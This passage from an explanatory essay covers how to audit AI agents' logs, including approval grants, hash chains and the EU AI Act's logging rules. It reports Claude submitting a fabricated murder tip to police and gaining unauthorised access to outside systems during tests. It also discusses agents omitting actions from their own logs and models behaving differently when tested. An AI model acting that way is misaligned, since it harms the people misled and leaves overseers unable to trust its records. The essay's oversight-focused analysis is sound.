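The proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, but an auditor still has to judge whether it was worth doing. The lender could prove just as rigorously that it had met a threshold of 0.50, or that it had passed on test applications chosen to make it look good. In the New York audit that used randomly generated scores, a proof would have confirmed only the arithmetic of a meaningless test. Proving that a model passed also doesn't show that customers get the same model. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently when their software detected an emissions test. To rule this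 out, the lender would also need proofs for its everyday decisions.

Nobody can yet express "this model has no hidden objective" as a calculation, so such a proof cannot establish it. Anthropic could, however, in principle commit to its confidential benchmark scores and prove that they yield a growth rate of 1.9. Readers would then know that METR's arithmetic was right without seeing the scores. They would still have to trust that the scores were genuine, and the estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration would remain a judgement.

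## Checking a claim about an AI agent against its records

A cryptographic proof can show that a company calculated correctly, but not that its input data were genuine. Records of AI agents raise a similar problem, because an agent often writes its own log. Zhao explores this problem through a constructed case in which a firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarise them and send them by email. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, a user clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window, and the agent then emails a document to a press address. Whether a person approved that email depends on what the firm means by approval.

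### Rewriting the firm's claim

The firm's statement also leaves out the period it covers and the records that could prove it wrong. The rewritten version has all the elements of an auditable claim:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person approves every external email." |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
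| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log (written by the agent); grant log (written by the authorization server); delivery log (written by the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if one such email broke the policy; supported if the records cover every such email and each one met it; otherwise undecidable |

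The authorization server is the program that issues grants, which are permissions. Every external email has to pass through the mail gateway, which calculates the hash of each attachment, so the auditor can check that the agent sent the document the person approved.

The new claim is narrower than the original. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The claim excludes emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of a message without affecting the verdict. The firm should publish the rewritten claim next to the verdict, or readers may think the auditor checked the broader one.

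### Five states of the evidence

Suppose the auditor first receives only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. She can already report that the agent has more access than it needs. But the configuration doesn't record emails, so she can't yet tell whether the claim about March is true.

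Next she receives the three logs, and for one email they agree:

```
4 March
10:02:11  authorization server   user Alvarez approves grant g-5531
10:02:14  agent                  sends email tx-19 under grant g-5531
10:02:15  mail gateway           delivers tx-19
(recipient and attachment hash are the same in all three logs)
```

This email met the policy. To support the claim, she would have to match every other March delivery in the same way.

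The email to the press address, tx-23, fails the check. The agent's log contains Alvarez's confirmation in the chat window but no grant, and the gateway's log shows that the email was delivered. The server's log, which is complete for the period in which anyone could have approved the email, has no grant for it either. That one exception contradicts the claim, however many other emails complied. The verdict means only that the firm broke its own policy, and Alvarez may well have wanted to send the document.

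For another email, tx-31, the agent's log has no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have contained a grant, so the auditor cannot call this a violation. She reports the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In the last state, the agent's log is signed and passes every tampering check. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

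### Three conditions for a verdict of "supported"

Financial auditors already check whether a company recorded every transaction and whether the right person approved it. An agent makes both checks harder because it may be the only source of the transaction and approval records. Zhao proves that the evidence must meet three conditions to support a claim like the firm's.

The proofs all use the same idea. Suppose that in one version of March, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. Both versions produce the same log, but the claim is true only in the first. An auditor who has only this log cannot tell which version happened, so a verdict of "supported" would be a guess.

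The first condition is therefore that a record the agent does not write, such as the gateway's log, covers the agent's actions. The auditor compares this log with the agent's own in both directions, looking for deliveries that the agent's log omits and for entries with no matching delivery, which may be emails that never went out.

Second, the approval must be tied to the exact action. If Alvarez approves sending a contract to the outside lawyer and the agent then changes the recipient, a log entry reading "email approved" would still look correct. A grant that names the recipient and the hash would not match the altered email. An internet standard for agent identity, still in draft in September 2026, requires logs to include the action an agent requested but does not require details such as the recipient.

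Zhao argues that having a person confirm every email individually may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Someone who clicks "confirm" 200 times a day probably isn't reading each message. Careful approval of a small batch may therefore be worth more, though neither kind of record shows what the person understood.

The third condition is that the log must be complete, which is different from being protected against tampering. Many audit logs use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. Here is a toy version for four emails, with the codes 12, 30, 31 and 46:

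```
hash = remainder of (7 × previous hash + code) after division by 97

                          codes             hashes
all four logged           12, 30, 31, 46    12, 17, 53, 29
third entry deleted       12, 30, 46        12, 17, 29    (29 should be 68)
third email never logged  12, 30, 46        12, 17, 68    (all correct)
```

An auditor can detect that someone deleted the third entry from a hash-chained log because the last hash no longer matches. But if an agent sends four emails and logs only three, every hash is correct, and the log is identical to that of an agent that sent only three. A signature doesn't reveal the missing email either, since it only confirms who supplied the entries.

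The firm could also delete the third entry and recalculate the last hash, which would produce the same final row. An outside party can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original final hash, 29. If an email was never in the log, the copied hash can't reveal it, but the gateway's log can.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) that tested this on the harness, the software that runs an agent. They introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, as the argument predicts, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The outside log's result is encouraging, but 28 faults are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as about one in ten.

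Zhao's proofs also assume that the gateway and the authorization server are accurate and beyond the control of the team that runs the agent. In the example, other teams at the same firm run them, which is enough if the auditor is worried about a faulty agent or a careless team. If she suspects the firm itself, she needs a record from outside it, perhaps from the recipients' mail servers. Coverage also requires that the agent has no way around the gateway. An agent with a web browser could paste a document into an online form, and no mail log would contain it.

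### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

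The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. Zhao gives the new dates, citing an amending regulation of 8 July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Logging duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by certain laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

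The firm's email agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so this duty might never apply to it. Even where the duty applies, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle the firm's claim or require anyone other than the system's operator to write them. The firm could have had a system capable of automatic logging in all five states of the example.

Article 14, which applies from the same dates, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. A log of their confirmations is not evidence that they can do either. Technical standards may add some detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

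### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one of the pages had a police tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had run commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data.

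The records were enough to reconstruct what Claude did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Claude left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic also had the instructions for the test, which told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the submission in their own records, marked as spam and never passed on to investigators. Two organisations had recorded the event separately, much as the agent and the gateway do in the email case.

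Neither record led anyone to detect the incident quickly. The police had an anonymous tip that nothing identified as written by an AI. Anthropic had the test logs but discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and took at least another nine days to tell the police. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Neither side knew there was anything to compare, and an independent record is of little use until someone compares it with the agent's log.

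Full records wouldn't settle whether Claude had followed its instructions, either. The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and it's debatable whether a false murder tip is "destructive". Most people would probably say it is, since it could waste detectives' time or mislead them. But an auditor would have to report that the instructions were too vague for a clear verdict. A rule against submitting any form on a live website would have been easy to check.

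Another investigation by the company shows how hard it can be to know whether a set of logs is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. These came from other runs with internet access, and Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR. A company that kept logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could have deleted the January transcript by then.

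Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The company published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The discovery shows that "no other cases of similar or worse severity" is a much narrower claim than "no other incidents". It doesn't prove that the search method failed, because the tip may have been outside the search or been classed as less serious.

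Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. It has also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the October report. Passing that test is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would catch a new kind of misbehaviour, because the designers already knew those cases. Outsiders can't check much of the report because Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

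### Who owes the explanation and who has the evidence

The Philadelphia police had to answer to the public for their tip line, but Anthropic had the evidence about where the tip came from. This split between responsibility and evidence is common in ordinary business too. Piernot explains that an automated decision usually involves several companies, and that the firm using an AI service often logs only the inputs and outputs. Its logs may omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings and any later processing of the output.

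Imagine that the document in tx-23 belonged to a client, who asks the firm how it reached the press. The evidence might be spread out like this:

| What the client wants to know | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone approve the email? | Grant log | The firm |
| What had the agent read before it sent the email? | List of retrieved documents | The firm or its cloud provider |
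| What instructions was the agent following? | Prompt and settings at the time | The supplier of the agent software |
| Had the model changed since the firm tested it? | Model version and change log | The model's developer |

The firm owes the client an answer, but the first record is the only one it can be sure of getting. If the developer has replaced the model without recording the change, it may be impossible to tell which version sent the email.

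A firm can reduce this risk when it buys the software by asking, as Zhao advises, who writes each record and whether the firm, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. More logging also increases the risk of theft, because a second copy of every email would be another store of confidential documents. For the claim about approvals, the gateway can record the recipient and the attachment's hash without keeping the document.

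None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police, who were not Anthropic's customers in the test and learned of it only because the company told them. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the research lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

### Why the model acted

Anthropic's tentative explanation for the false tip is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. Some details fit this explanation. Claude referred to a description of the suspect, although the page contained none, and asked the police to contact it but left the contact fields empty. Someone planning a convincing lie would probably have avoided these mistakes.

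But the same log could have come from a model that recognised the form as real and submitted it anyway to complete the task. Any reasoning Claude wrote down at the time would be useful but not conclusive evidence, since models sometimes describe steps they did not take.

Anthropic could test its explanation by building two offline copies of the page, identical except that one describes the form as a practice exercise and the other as a live police service, and running Claude on each a few hundred times. If Claude submitted invented tips equally often on both, the description would seem to make little difference to its behaviour. If it did so mainly on the practice page, the company's explanation would be more plausible. Either result would show how Claude tends to behave, but would leave some doubt about why it submitted the tip on 18 July.
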